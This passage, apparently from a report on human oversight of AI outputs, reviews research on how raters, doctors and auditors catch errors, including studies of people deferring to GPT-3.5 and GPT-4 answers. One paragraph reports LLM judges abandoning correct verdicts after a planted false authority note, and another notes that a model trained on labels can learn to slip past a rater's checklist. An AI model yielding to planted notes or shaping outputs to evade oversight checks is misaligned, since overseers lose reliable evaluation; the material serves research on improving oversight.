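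Three retina specialists graded each photograph independently. They then reviewed every photograph they disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus. Krause and colleagues treated the consensus as the correct grade and compared it with the majority vote from the specialists' independent grades.

The consensus grade differed from the majority vote for 113 of 1,813 photographs (6%). It was more severe in 97 of these and less severe in 16. Most changes involved early disease. The majority vote had found no retinopathy in 58 of the 125 photographs that the consensus graded as mild, and in 22 of the 144 that it graded as moderate. Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussions also graded the same photographs. The table shows how well everyone detected moderate or worse disease, judged against the consensus.

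| Grader | Diseased photographs missed | Other photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single retina specialist | 18% to 26% | 0.7% to 0.9% |
| Majority of three specialists | 12% | 0.6% |
| Single ophthalmologist | 24% to 25% | 0.9% to 2.5% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 16% | 1.9% |

Voting reduced the false approval rate in both groups, but the specialists still found a substantial share of cases only after discussion.

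A retina specialist examined 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority and the consensus to find out which signs were responsible. This analysis doesn't cover the specialists' own majority vote. The most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, in 69 cases, and in 63 of these the ophthalmologists had graded the disease one step too low. In another 39 cases, the graders disagreed about whether a mark was a real lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and the consensus was usually the less severe grade. In 30 cases, they disagreed about whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded as mild or moderate.

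Voting does little to correct errors that graders share. If a speck of dust looks like a microaneurysm to one grader, it may well look like one to the next. Krause and colleagues found that such artefacts caused consistent disagreements across many images. In discussion, a specialist who recognises the speck can tell the others what it is. The specialists, like the crowdworkers who exchanged arguments about hard questions, had no reason to mislead one another.

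The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from discussion. The specialists also looked at the disputed photographs again, which might have revealed some microaneurysms without any discussion. Krause and colleagues also report that the boundaries between grades were vague at first and that many disagreements disappeared once the specialists had agreed on more precise definitions. Some grades may therefore have changed because a definition became stricter or looser, even though the specialists saw the same lesions as before.

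The study also had no independent test of whether the consensus was right. The best evidence that it was comes from an image-reading model. A microaneurysm may occupy a single pixel or less in a photograph shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, but it covers about seven at 779 by 779. If the consensus labels reflected real microaneurysms, a model with sharper images should match them better, and it did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, sharper images raised the model's score for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus labels, but by only about 0.01 against the majority vote. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had also tuned the model on consensus labels from other photographs.

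Discussion was too expensive to use on all of the roughly 1.7 million training images. Krause and colleagues used it for 3,737 additional images (equal to 0.22% of the training set), which they then used to tune the model and choose between designs. The finished model performed about as well as individual ophthalmologists and retina specialists. A company that labels AI outputs could similarly reserve discussion for a small set of labels and use those to check the rest.

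The three retina specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed. If all three missed the same microaneurysm, the photograph kept its label of "no retinopathy" and the error never appeared in the results. Raters' discussions should therefore include some outputs that every rater approved.

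## Non-experts given half an hour and a search engine

The retina specialists could settle their disagreements because each of them knew what a microaneurysm looks like. Many people who rate AI answers lack that kind of knowledge and have to look things up. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives some indication of how much a search engine can help them. Experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be too hard for skilled people from other fields to answer by searching the web.

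### Nine points above guessing

According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, skilled non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly with more than 30 minutes per question and unrestricted web access. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that were clear in retrospect. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. After the same adjustment for guessing used for the reading questions, the non-experts found about 12% of the answers and the experts 53%. Readers in *QuALITY* with a 45-second limit found 31%.

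Those readers would have recognised most of the answers if they had reached the right page. The GPQA non-experts had time to reach many pages but often couldn't use what was on them. Suppose a question asks what a molecule turns into after four successive reactions. A search engine will find a description of each reaction, but a lawyer who reads all four still has to work out which part of the molecule reacts first, which takes months of studying chemistry to learn.

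One accuracy figure at one time allowance can't prove a ceiling exists. On the simple detection curve, finding 12% of answers in 30 minutes fits a ceiling of 12%, but also a ceiling of 100% with a time constant of about four hours. In the second case, an hour per question would raise accuracy to about 42%, and four hours would bring non-experts roughly level with the experts. A company that pays for labels would hardly care about the difference, because few raters will ever get four hours per answer.

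The question writers wanted questions that non-experts would struggle with even with half an hour and a search engine, so non-experts could probably find many more of the mistakes chatbots ordinarily make in that time.

GPQA also tested answering, while a rater usually checks someone else's answer. Checking can be easier, since a non-expert who couldn't work out the four reactions might still notice that a chatbot's explanation contradicts itself or misstates a boiling point. It can also be harder, because a fluent explanation may persuade a rater who would otherwise have stayed unsure. The 34% therefore isn't an estimate of how often non-experts would catch a wrong answer, and the false approval rate could be well above or below a rate inferred from it.

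On questions like these, the answers that raters check now often come from models that outperform the experts. The best model in June 2026 scored 94.1% on Diamond, a subset of 198 of the hardest questions, according to the benchmark tracker labindex, compared with 81.3% for expert validators. A rater could label 94% of that model's answers correctly by approving all of them. A more careful rater would also be difficult to score. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, so some of the model's apparent errors may be errors in the gold labels.

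### What people added to a weaker model

Early evidence on people working with a model was encouraging. Bowman and colleagues gave readers five minutes per story in one experiment but set no time limit in a second, which used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Four people answered 100 questions alone and another 100 while chatting with a model. The last row of the table is an estimate from a simple rule.

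| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimate: person answers if sure, otherwise copies the model | 75.6% | 72.0% |

People using the model did better than the model alone and better than they did without it. Bowman and colleagues linked this to how participants questioned the model, for instance by asking about each option separately or by resetting the conversation to check whether its answers were consistent.

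Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation bias* and suggested that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. These results fit that explanation. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to end in right answers more often.

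The estimate in the table is the accuracy this rule could achieve. If people know some answers and guess the rest, an unaided accuracy of 57.2% means that they know about 43%. If they answered those themselves and copied the model on the others, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly the observed figure. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on questions the person knows and doesn't know. Longer conversations also aren't evidence that questioning the model did harm, because people ask more about hard questions, just as other raters spend longer on hard items.

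On the reading questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, and the rule gives a figure about five points below the observed one. Participants could look up the model's quotations in the story, so they could check the model without relying on what they already knew.

If the explanation for the exam questions is right, the benefit will shrink as models learn more. A person who knows one answer in ten, working with a model that gets 94% right, could raise accuracy by only about half a percentage point by following the same rule. To add more, they would have to recognise the model's errors on questions they can't answer themselves.

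Chatting with the model also raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four people's answers by confidence, the combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### Seven minutes of questioning

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on subjects that participants would know little about. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, could then question GPT-3.5, and could change their answer afterwards. GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and participants knew that it was usually but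 not always right. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Participants would have scored 75% by simply accepting the model's original answers.

Participants were much less accurate on questions the model had got wrong than on those it had got right. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally answered incorrectly, and Recchia and colleagues counted 72 participants (38%) who ended up with the right answer to it. The overall average implies about 82% accuracy on the other questions, so participants rejected about 103 correct answers and caught 72 errors.

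Questioning the model can explain at most 40 of those 72 cases. In these, participants drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from the model's replies, or both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. The remaining 12 included mistaken entries and cases where participants learned nothing useful from the conversation.

Participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but on average they shifted towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. After an average shift, someone who began undecided would have given the model's answer a probability of 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

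### Arguments for both answers

Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Psychologists had already found that considering the opposite possibility can reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes.

When the model was wrong, these participants were right more often than the other group (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison in advance. Overall, 73% of their final answers were right, compared with 69% in the other group, and the arguments had no significant effect on how much accuracy improved. A real benefit on the questions the model got wrong could easily be too small to detect in the overall average, because they made up only a quarter of the total. If the whole four-point difference came from those questions, the difference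 on them would be 16 points.

The arguments may have worked mainly by making people more cautious. Participants who read them moved less towards the model's answer in general, and they showed no clear sign of becoming better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Since the model was usually right, this caution made their stated probabilities somewhat less accurate overall. Still, Recchia and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on questions the model had got right, so these participants didn't simply become more suspicious of everything.

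*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also suggests that seeing both sides helps people who start with a mistaken belief. Non-experts judged claims about little-known developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Their accuracy improved after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5. When a single copy argued for an assigned answer, accuracy didn't change significantly (51% before, 49% after).

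### Twenty minutes of research

Seven minutes may have been too short, and the first study's participants had only the model they were judging as a source of information. The second study addressed both problems. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 UK freelancers who had done well enough on a small version of the task, and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. The topics were the same as in the first study, with medical questions on surgery and Lojban questions on translation.

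For each question, participants recorded a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and using no other AI systems. Finally, they gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. At 20 minutes per question, the research would add up to about 1,700 hours.

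Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, GPT-4 included questions about the exact meaning of each disputed word and marked them as high priority.

People with the list got 73% of answers right and people without it got 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer on top of the $17.50 fee. They could also stop early or continue beyond 20 minutes, though few continued. The instructions had also changed, and the group was small, so the bonus may not be the reason.

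Since accepting every answer would have scored 75%, participants again rejected slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. Their research roughly doubled, on average, the odds they gave to the correct answer. But that average would rise even if they only became more confident in GPT-4's answers, because those were usually right.

The results for GPT-4's wrong answers show that this is part of what happened. After their research, both groups were more confident in its answer than before, even when it was wrong and they could earn the bonus. The total increase in the odds they gave its answer was about twice as large when it was right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The list of questions reduced people's trust in right answers but not in wrong ones, which is the opposite of what a checking aid should do.

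Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, while two others got 50% and 58%. If group membership made no difference, the chance that both of the best scorers would come from this small group is under 1%. This is weak evidence, because people weren't assigned to the group at random and the pattern was noticed after the fact. But the pattern would make sense if reading the model's answer first helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

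### How checking can strengthen an error

Suppose a rater knows that a model is right 75% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 3 to 1. The answer rests on six claims. If it is right, all six are true, and if it is wrong, exactly one is false. The rater has time to check three claims picked at random, and all three are true. A wrong answer would pass this check half the time, so the odds should double to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

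Even a perfectly logical rater will therefore become more confident in a wrong answer half the time. In the other half, the rater finds the false claim and confidence drops to zero. Averaged over all wrong answers, confidence falls from 75% to 43%, or to 16% if the rater has time to check five claims.

Suppose the rater expects the answer to be right and checks the claims that are easiest to confirm, such as definitions of legal terms. These don't include the false claim, that an exception applies to this contract. If the rater treats these checks as random, their confidence in the answer rises to 86% after three claims and 95% after five. Extra time makes this rater more certain of the wrong answer, while one who checks claims at random becomes less certain on average.

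The simple detection curve assumes that an error not yet found is equally likely to be found in every minute, so it doesn't account for how the rater searches. A rater who follows the model's reasoning may have almost no chance of finding the error in any minute, and may stop early because everything checked so far seemed correct. Doctors who reread a patient's notes with one disease in mind face the same problem.

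Recchia and colleagues favour this explanation, suggesting that participants became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. Another possibility is that, because much of a language model's training data comes from the web, a question that misleads GPT-4 may also lead people to misleading pages. Careful, open-minded researchers would then become more confident in the same wrong answers. The ten people who worked alone offer a way to test this. If they chose GPT-4's wrong answers about as often as everyone else did, seeing its answer first can't have caused many of the errors.

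Similar behaviour appears in AI systems that judge other AI systems' work. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave such judges tools to gather their own evidence. A false note from a supposed authority, with no bearing on the correct verdict, still overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In some cases the judge stopped at the first piece of evidence that agreed with the note. In others, it checked, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. The judges were language models, so we can infer little about how often people would do the same.

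### Countermeasures that worked and didn't

Both of Recchia's studies tried to keep people from deferring to the model. Participants committed to a first guess, knew that the model was sometimes wrong, and had suggestions for checking it. Of all the measures tried, only the arguments for both answers showed a benefit when the model was wrong. They gave people a reason to believe the other answer, whereas the research questions mostly directed people back to claims in the answer they had just read. The medical reflection procedure is more like the arguments because it includes alternative diagnoses.

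The quality of the research questions may matter just as much. Experts thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one question on the list usually pointed to the problem, but participants had to pick it out from about six and then understand what they found. A list written by someone who knew where the model tends to fail could work better.

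The effort needed to reject an answer also affects what raters accept. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review greenhouse gas emissions values that AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The right value was in the table, so most of these errors were search-limited. Participants who had to supply the correct value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

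Participants' attitudes mattered more than their age or other demographics. Those who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught errors more reliably. They were also more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting more.

Extra time may help in some of these situations. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and co-workers in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. We can't tell from Recchia's second study whether 40 minutes would have been better or worse than 20, because everyone had roughly the same target time. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments that vary the time and separate out cases where the rater starts out believing the wrong answer. Such experiments should also hide the model's answer from some raters until they have done their own research, to test whether when raters see the answer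 matters more than how long they have.

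## Auditors using checklists to look for fraud

Auditors looking for fraud are looking for something people have tried to hide, unlike code reviewers and doctors, who mostly look for errors that nobody has hidden. A company's managers prepare the accounts, and after a few audits they know roughly what the auditor will check. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that auditors spend most of their effort on the accounts they think most likely to be wrong, so managers can misstate the others. Fraud therefore resembles an optimized output, although a fraudster plans the deception, while a training process can favour hidden errors without anyone planning them.

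Emory Business' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes a research case modelled on an enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC alleged that a company had worked with a few of its distributors on channel stuffing (shipping them more than they need so that it can record sales early) and bill-and-hold schemes (recording sales of goods that haven't been delivered).

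Suppose the company has 200 distributors and four are part of the scheme. An auditor who asks 20 random distributors to confirm their purchases has a 35% chance of reaching at least one of the four. Asking 40 raises the chance to 59%. But a distributor in the scheme can confirm the false sale, so asking more distributors may not expose the fraud. An auditor who suspected this scheme would look for unusually large orders at the end of a quarter and check whether the distributors ever paid for them.

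### Lower ratings for a fraudulent company

Audit firms commonly give their staff checklists of warning signs, or red flags, such as heavy debt or a board that one family controls. According to *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness* (Moyes, 2007), the list in the US auditing standards grew from 25 red flags in SAS No. 82 to 42 in its replacement, SAS No. 99.

Pincus (1989) compared auditors who had a questionnaire of red flags with auditors who didn't, on one case with fraud and one without. Wood (2012) reports in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* that the questionnaire made no significant difference to ratings of fraud risk in the case without fraud, but that in the case with fraud, auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who didn't.

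Ratings fell only in the fraud case, which suggests that the questionnaire made auditors worse at telling the two companies apart. If it had only made them more trusting, ratings might have fallen in both cases. However, ratings of the honest company may have been too low to fall much further, and one fraud case is not enough to establish how the questionnaire would perform on others.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud from the SEC's enforcement files. They varied whether auditors had a standard risk checklist and whether they had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of tests. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective tests for fraud, judged against a benchmark validated by experts. They were also no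 more willing to consult a fraud specialist.

The experiment included no honest company, so the lower ratings could reflect more trust in general. If the groups were about equal in size, only a difference of roughly half a standard deviation or more would have been statistically significant. Small experiments that find significant effects tend to overestimate them, so the true harm may be smaller.

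### Telling signs among harmless ones

Wood's own experiment tested one explanation for these results, called dilution, in which irrelevant facts can weaken the effect of relevant ones on people's judgments. Suppose 5% of companies like the client commit fraud, and the auditor finds a sign that is eight times as common in fraudulent companies as in honest ones. The auditor's estimate of the probability of fraud should rise to about 30%. If the auditor then reads ten irrelevant facts and treats each as slight reassurance, cutting the odds by a tenth each time, the estimate falls to about 13%.

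A checklist might give auditors a picture of a typical fraudulent company. They could then count anything that doesn't match the picture as a sign of honesty, even if it has nothing to do with fraud.

Wood recruited 140 audit seniors from the largest accounting firms. Seniors supervise much of the day-to-day work of an audit. The participants read about an imaginary textbook publisher and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher). In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals, and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. In the low-risk version, managers had fixed salaries, and six of the seven directors were outsiders. Some auditors also read six facts that experienced colleagues had judged irrelevant, such as the company dropping one of its 11 holidays. About half the auditors completed a checklist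 of 19 red flags.

| | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 | −0.50 |
| High risk, no checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 | +0.53 |
| Low risk, checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 | −0.76 |
| Low risk, no checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 | −0.24 |

On average, irrelevant facts lowered checklist users' ratings by 0.63 points and raised other auditors' ratings by 0.15. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). Wood concludes that the checklist increased dilution and impaired judgment.

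The ratings are less worrying than that conclusion suggests. With irrelevant facts added, checklist users rated the high-risk company almost the same as other auditors did, and without those facts they rated it nearly a point higher. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, checklist users' ratings of the high-risk and low-risk companies differed by about 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the other auditors. That advantage could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what Pincus found. Wood's checklist covered the signs that distinguished the two companies, including control by a small group and unrealistic sales incentives, so it may have helped auditors notice them.

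Dilution is therefore a plausible drawback of checklists, but it probably doesn't explain all of Pincus's result. Dilution also varies between experiments. *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors judgments using a frequency response mode* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) describes earlier work in which irrelevant evidence made auditors' fraud ratings less extreme, but Wood's auditors without a checklist showed no significant dilution.

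More time may not stop irrelevant facts from diluting auditors' judgments. Wood cites an experiment by Glover (1997) in which time pressure reduced dilution without eliminating it, perhaps because hurried auditors skip the least important facts first. Experience may help more, since in a study by Shelton (1999) irrelevant facts affected seniors but not partners and experienced managers. Wood suggests having a manager make the judgment from the senior's completed checklist, or calculating the risk mechanically from the ticked items. A mechanical score would ignore irrelevant facts, but also any sign of fraud that isn't on the list.

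### Stopping at the end of the list

Auditors might also stop looking once they have ticked every box. Pincus suggested that questionnaire users may have considered fewer relevant signs than other auditors. In Wood's experiment, checklist users spent 26 minutes on the task, compared with 23 for the others. Nothing suggests that they stopped early, but they may have spent the extra three minutes on the form rather than on searching the case more thoroughly.

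White and Harding studied this more directly in *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Twenty auditors in Sydney thought aloud as they searched a 124-page file on a wine producer for significant risks, not all of them related to fraud. Nine received an optional 20-item checklist. None followed it blindly, and only three really used it, at the end, to check for anything they had missed. Auditors given the checklist found an average of 3.2 of the seven risks, and the others found 3.0. The sample was so small that the checklist could have raised or lowered the average by more than one risk without the experiment detecting it.

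In the recordings, auditors whose thinking more often resembled ticking off a mental list read fewer documents (a correlation of −0.50), which may point to a problem with working from a list. But these auditors chose their own approach, and nobody held them accountable for the result. When a firm requires a signed checklist, completing it may give auditors a much stronger reason to stop searching. White and Harding also cite a 1997 study by Glover, Prawitt and Spilker in which people relied too heavily on a checklist even when they knew it was inaccurate.

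A checklist that merely sent auditors to every category of evidence probably wouldn't have helped much. The auditors already looked at an average of 7.9 of the eight categories and still missed more than half the risks. They read only about half the documents, though, so some of the risks they missed may have been in pages they never opened.

### Schemes that aren't on the list

Managers can read the published red flags too. They can appoint outside directors, keep debt within normal limits and commit the fraud in some other way. An auditor who finds none of the listed signs has then learned little about whether the company is honest, but may still feel reassured.

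The closest evidence on this point is Asare and Wright's finding that auditors who started with a standard programme of tests planned worse tests for the fraud they faced. But the comparison doesn't show whether they overlooked the scheme or saw it and failed to adapt their tests. Failing to adapt seems common in practice. Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, cite inspections by the US audit regulator which found that auditors failed to change their standard procedures effectively in response to fraud risk.

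A direct test would put two frauds in the same file, one with signs that are on a checklist and one without, and give the checklist to half the auditors. If the checklist draws attention away from everything else, auditors who have it should find the listed fraud more often than the other auditors do, and the unlisted fraud less often. The security experiment with code reviewers doesn't test this either, because both flaws were related to items on the checklists.

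### What checklists secure

Experiments that use SEC enforcement cases may make checklists look less effective than they are. These cases are often frauds that a company's auditors missed, at least for a while, and those auditors probably used standard tools. If a routine stock count deters managers from inventing inventory, there is no fraud for researchers to study. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how many simple frauds checklists prevent.

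A checklist also guarantees that a tired or inexperienced auditor asks certain questions. A red flag can then give the auditor something specific to pursue. In *Testing an Intervention to Improve Audit Inquiry Quality*, auditors who knew about a particular red flag asked more specific questions, phrased as if a problem existed. A manager can deflect "Is everything in order with the distributors?" more easily than "Why did this distributor buy a year's supply on the last day of the quarter?"

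The evidence that checklists harm judgment is too limited to justify abandoning them. It seems sensible for auditors to keep using them for known fraud schemes and to add a method for finding other schemes.

### Brainstorming how the fraud might work

SAS No. 99 requires US auditors to brainstorm as a team in every audit about how fraud might occur, as Beasley and Jenkins explain. Tina Carpenter's *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment* (2007) compared the ideas of individual auditors with those their teams produced afterwards. The teams had fewer ideas overall but more good ones about fraud, including some that nobody had thought of alone. Their ratings of fraud risk also rose, especially when fraud was present, so the sessions seem to have done more than make everyone suspicious. However, the auditors had also had longer to think by then, so the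 comparison can't separate the benefit of discussion from that of a second look.

Evidence from real audits is weaker. For *Auditors' Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud* (2010), Joseph Brazel, Carpenter and Gregory Jenkins surveyed auditors about brainstorming sessions in 179 audits. The quality of the sessions varied considerably. Some evidence suggested that better sessions made teams' risk ratings match the warning signs more closely, but better teams may be good at both brainstorming and rating risk. According to NC State (2010), Brazel's university, the benefits disappeared when a leader arrived with well-known preconceptions. Junior auditors may be reluctant to propose a fraud scheme that their manager has already dismissed, so collecting everyone's ideas in writing before the leader speaks could help.

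A much larger study that seemed to support structured sessions is now marked as retracted, so its results shouldn't count as evidence. *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (Hunton and Gold-Nöteberg, 2010) reported that, among 2,614 auditors, teams that used open discussion produced fewer ideas than teams that used either of two more structured formats.

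Some teams treated brainstorming as just another checklist item. Landis, Jerris and Braswell report that in 2007 the US audit regulator complained that some teams held sessions too late, skipped them or ran them without key members. But leadership can make a difference. In *An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming*, researchers gave partners guidance on how to lead the sessions. The guidance was associated with more discussion of how managers might commit fraud, more fraud risks identified, including new ones, and some changes in the kinds of tests that teams planned.

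### Starting from the manager's goals

An auditor can also work alone and ask what a manager would gain from each oddity in the accounts. Suppose a company has sharply raised its customers' credit limits without setting aside more money for unpaid bills. An auditor with a checklist might record rapid sales growth and move on. But an auditor who knows that managers want to extend a run of rising profits might connect the higher limits with the unchanged reserve, and suspect that the company is selling to customers who can't pay and hiding the expected losses.

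Simon's 2008 dissertation, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, tested prompts that asked auditors to link red flags and unusual figures to managers' goals. Prompted auditors identified more of the risks relevant to the actual fraud, but no more risks overall. Requiring auditors to write down the figures they expected didn't increase the benefit.

Auditors who identified more relevant risks also chose more relevant tests. They may just have been better auditors, but the finding helps explain why higher risk ratings weren't associated with better tests in Asare and Wright's experiment. As Simon argues, auditors can distrust a manager without having any idea how the manager is cheating. A rater who gives a chatbot answer a low score for trustworthiness, but can't say which claim might be wrong, is in a similar position.

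Simon's prompts also used red flags, so they complement checklists. The prompts guide how people reason about what they find, as does the procedure that requires doctors to look for evidence against their first diagnosis.

### How far the comparison goes

In most of these experiments, auditors read a file that researchers had prepared, with the warning signs already in it. Wood's experiment took about half an hour, but she expects the same task in a real audit to take several hours over several days. Working auditors can also use that time to question staff, demand contracts and inspect warehouses, which may uncover signs that no summary contains. Raters of AI outputs usually get a finished answer and a few minutes, so in that respect they are more like the experiments' participants than like working auditors.

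The experiments also measured risk ratings and planned tests instead of frauds found. A higher risk rating helps only if someone then runs a test that exposes the fraud. A rater's label has a more direct effect, because an error the rater approves can enter the training data without further checks.

Fraud is rare, so many auditors have little experience of it, and they may not learn for years that they missed a case. A company that labels AI outputs can give raters much faster feedback by including some answers with known errors. It can also keep its checklist private, unlike the published red flags that auditors use. But privacy offers limited protection, because a model trained on the labels can learn to avoid the listed errors without access to the list. If raters then tick fewer boxes, the model may have improved, or the remaining errors may be ones the checklist doesn't cover. The company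 could find out by having some raters search the same outputs without the checklist and explain how each answer might mislead a user.

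## Thinking longer about false headlines and deceptive explanations

People who fabricate news stories intend to deceive, but readers often judge these stories in seconds from a headline. Psychologists have two competing theories of what happens when readers stop to think.

On the corrective (or classical) account, people believe false headlines because they rely on a quick impression, and deliberation lets them notice the mistake. On the motivated account, people deliberate to build a case for what they already favour, so more thought strengthens the first impression. A well-known political version, associated with Dan Kahan, predicts that a Democrat who thinks longer will believe more headlines that suit Democrats and fewer that suit Republicans, whether or not they are true.

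Correlations support both accounts. Kahan and colleagues found that people who are good with numbers disagree more along party lines about climate change and gun control, which fits the motivated account. Other researchers found that people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, are better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever party the headlines favor. But numerate and reflective people also differ from others in many other ways, so a better test is to change how much the same people deliberate.

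### Seven seconds, then no limit

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked 1,012 online participants whether each of 16 headlines from social media accurately described a real event. Half the headlines were false, and equal numbers favoured each political party. About 600 participants judged every headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds, roughly the average time needed to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of five dots while judging it. They then saw the headline again, with no time limit and no dots to remember. The other participants, about 400, judged each headline once, at their own pace.

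Deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but left belief in true ones almost unchanged, so participants became better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of believing a false headline fell by about a third (e^−0.38 ≈ 0.68). If 30% of people had believed a false headline at first, about 23% would have believed it after thinking. For true headlines, the coefficient was close to zero. A pre-test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines showed the same pattern.

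People more readily believed headlines that suited their own party, and this bias was about as strong after deliberation as before. But the estimate is imprecise: for false headlines, the 95% interval for deliberation's effect ranges from removing most of the partisan gap to increasing it by about three-quarters. So the experiment is good evidence that deliberation corrected errors, but weaker evidence that it didn't also increase bias.

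Another finding casts doubt on the motivated account. People who judged each headline once, with time to think, were more likely than hurried participants to believe true headlines that favoured the other party.

People who had first answered under time pressure also remained worse at telling true headlines from false ones, even after unlimited time, when the headlines were neutral or favoured the other party. Asking raters for a first impression, as the studies of non-experts judging chatbot answers did, may therefore make their later judgements less accurate, although those participants weren't rushing.

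Bago and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). High scorers were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and their advantage grew when they had time to think. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from time alone, because the hurried participants also had to remember a pattern of dots. It also can't show where the benefit levels off, because it compared only two conditions.

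### Headlines that fail on a second look

These headlines were well suited to deliberation. Few participants believed the false ones to begin with, and Bago and colleagues describe fake news as blatantly false. Suppose a reader who is already annoyed at politicians sees a headline about a state banning birthday cakes in schools and arresting a teacher for bringing one. The reader might accept it at once, but a few seconds later may wonder why nobody else has mentioned the arrest. The error is search-limited, but the reader only has to search their own memory, which takes seconds.

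Fabricated headlines spread when people share them while scrolling, so the ones that spread tend to be those that convince hurried readers. It is therefore unsurprising that people judge them better when they stop to think. If headlines had to convince careful readers to spread, fewer of those in circulation would fail on a second look.

Many errors in chatbot answers, such as a treaty dated two years too early, don't look odd to a reader who lacks the relevant knowledge. The answer may also include an explanation that gives the reader a reason to accept the answer.

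### When ChatGPT explains its verdict

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

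Workers who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw the passages were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes per claim, while those who saw a single explanation were right 74% of the time and took 1.0 minute. Overall, the explanations saved time without lowering accuracy, but they seem less useful when the claims that ChatGPT judged correctly (78% of them) are separated from those it got wrong.

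| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

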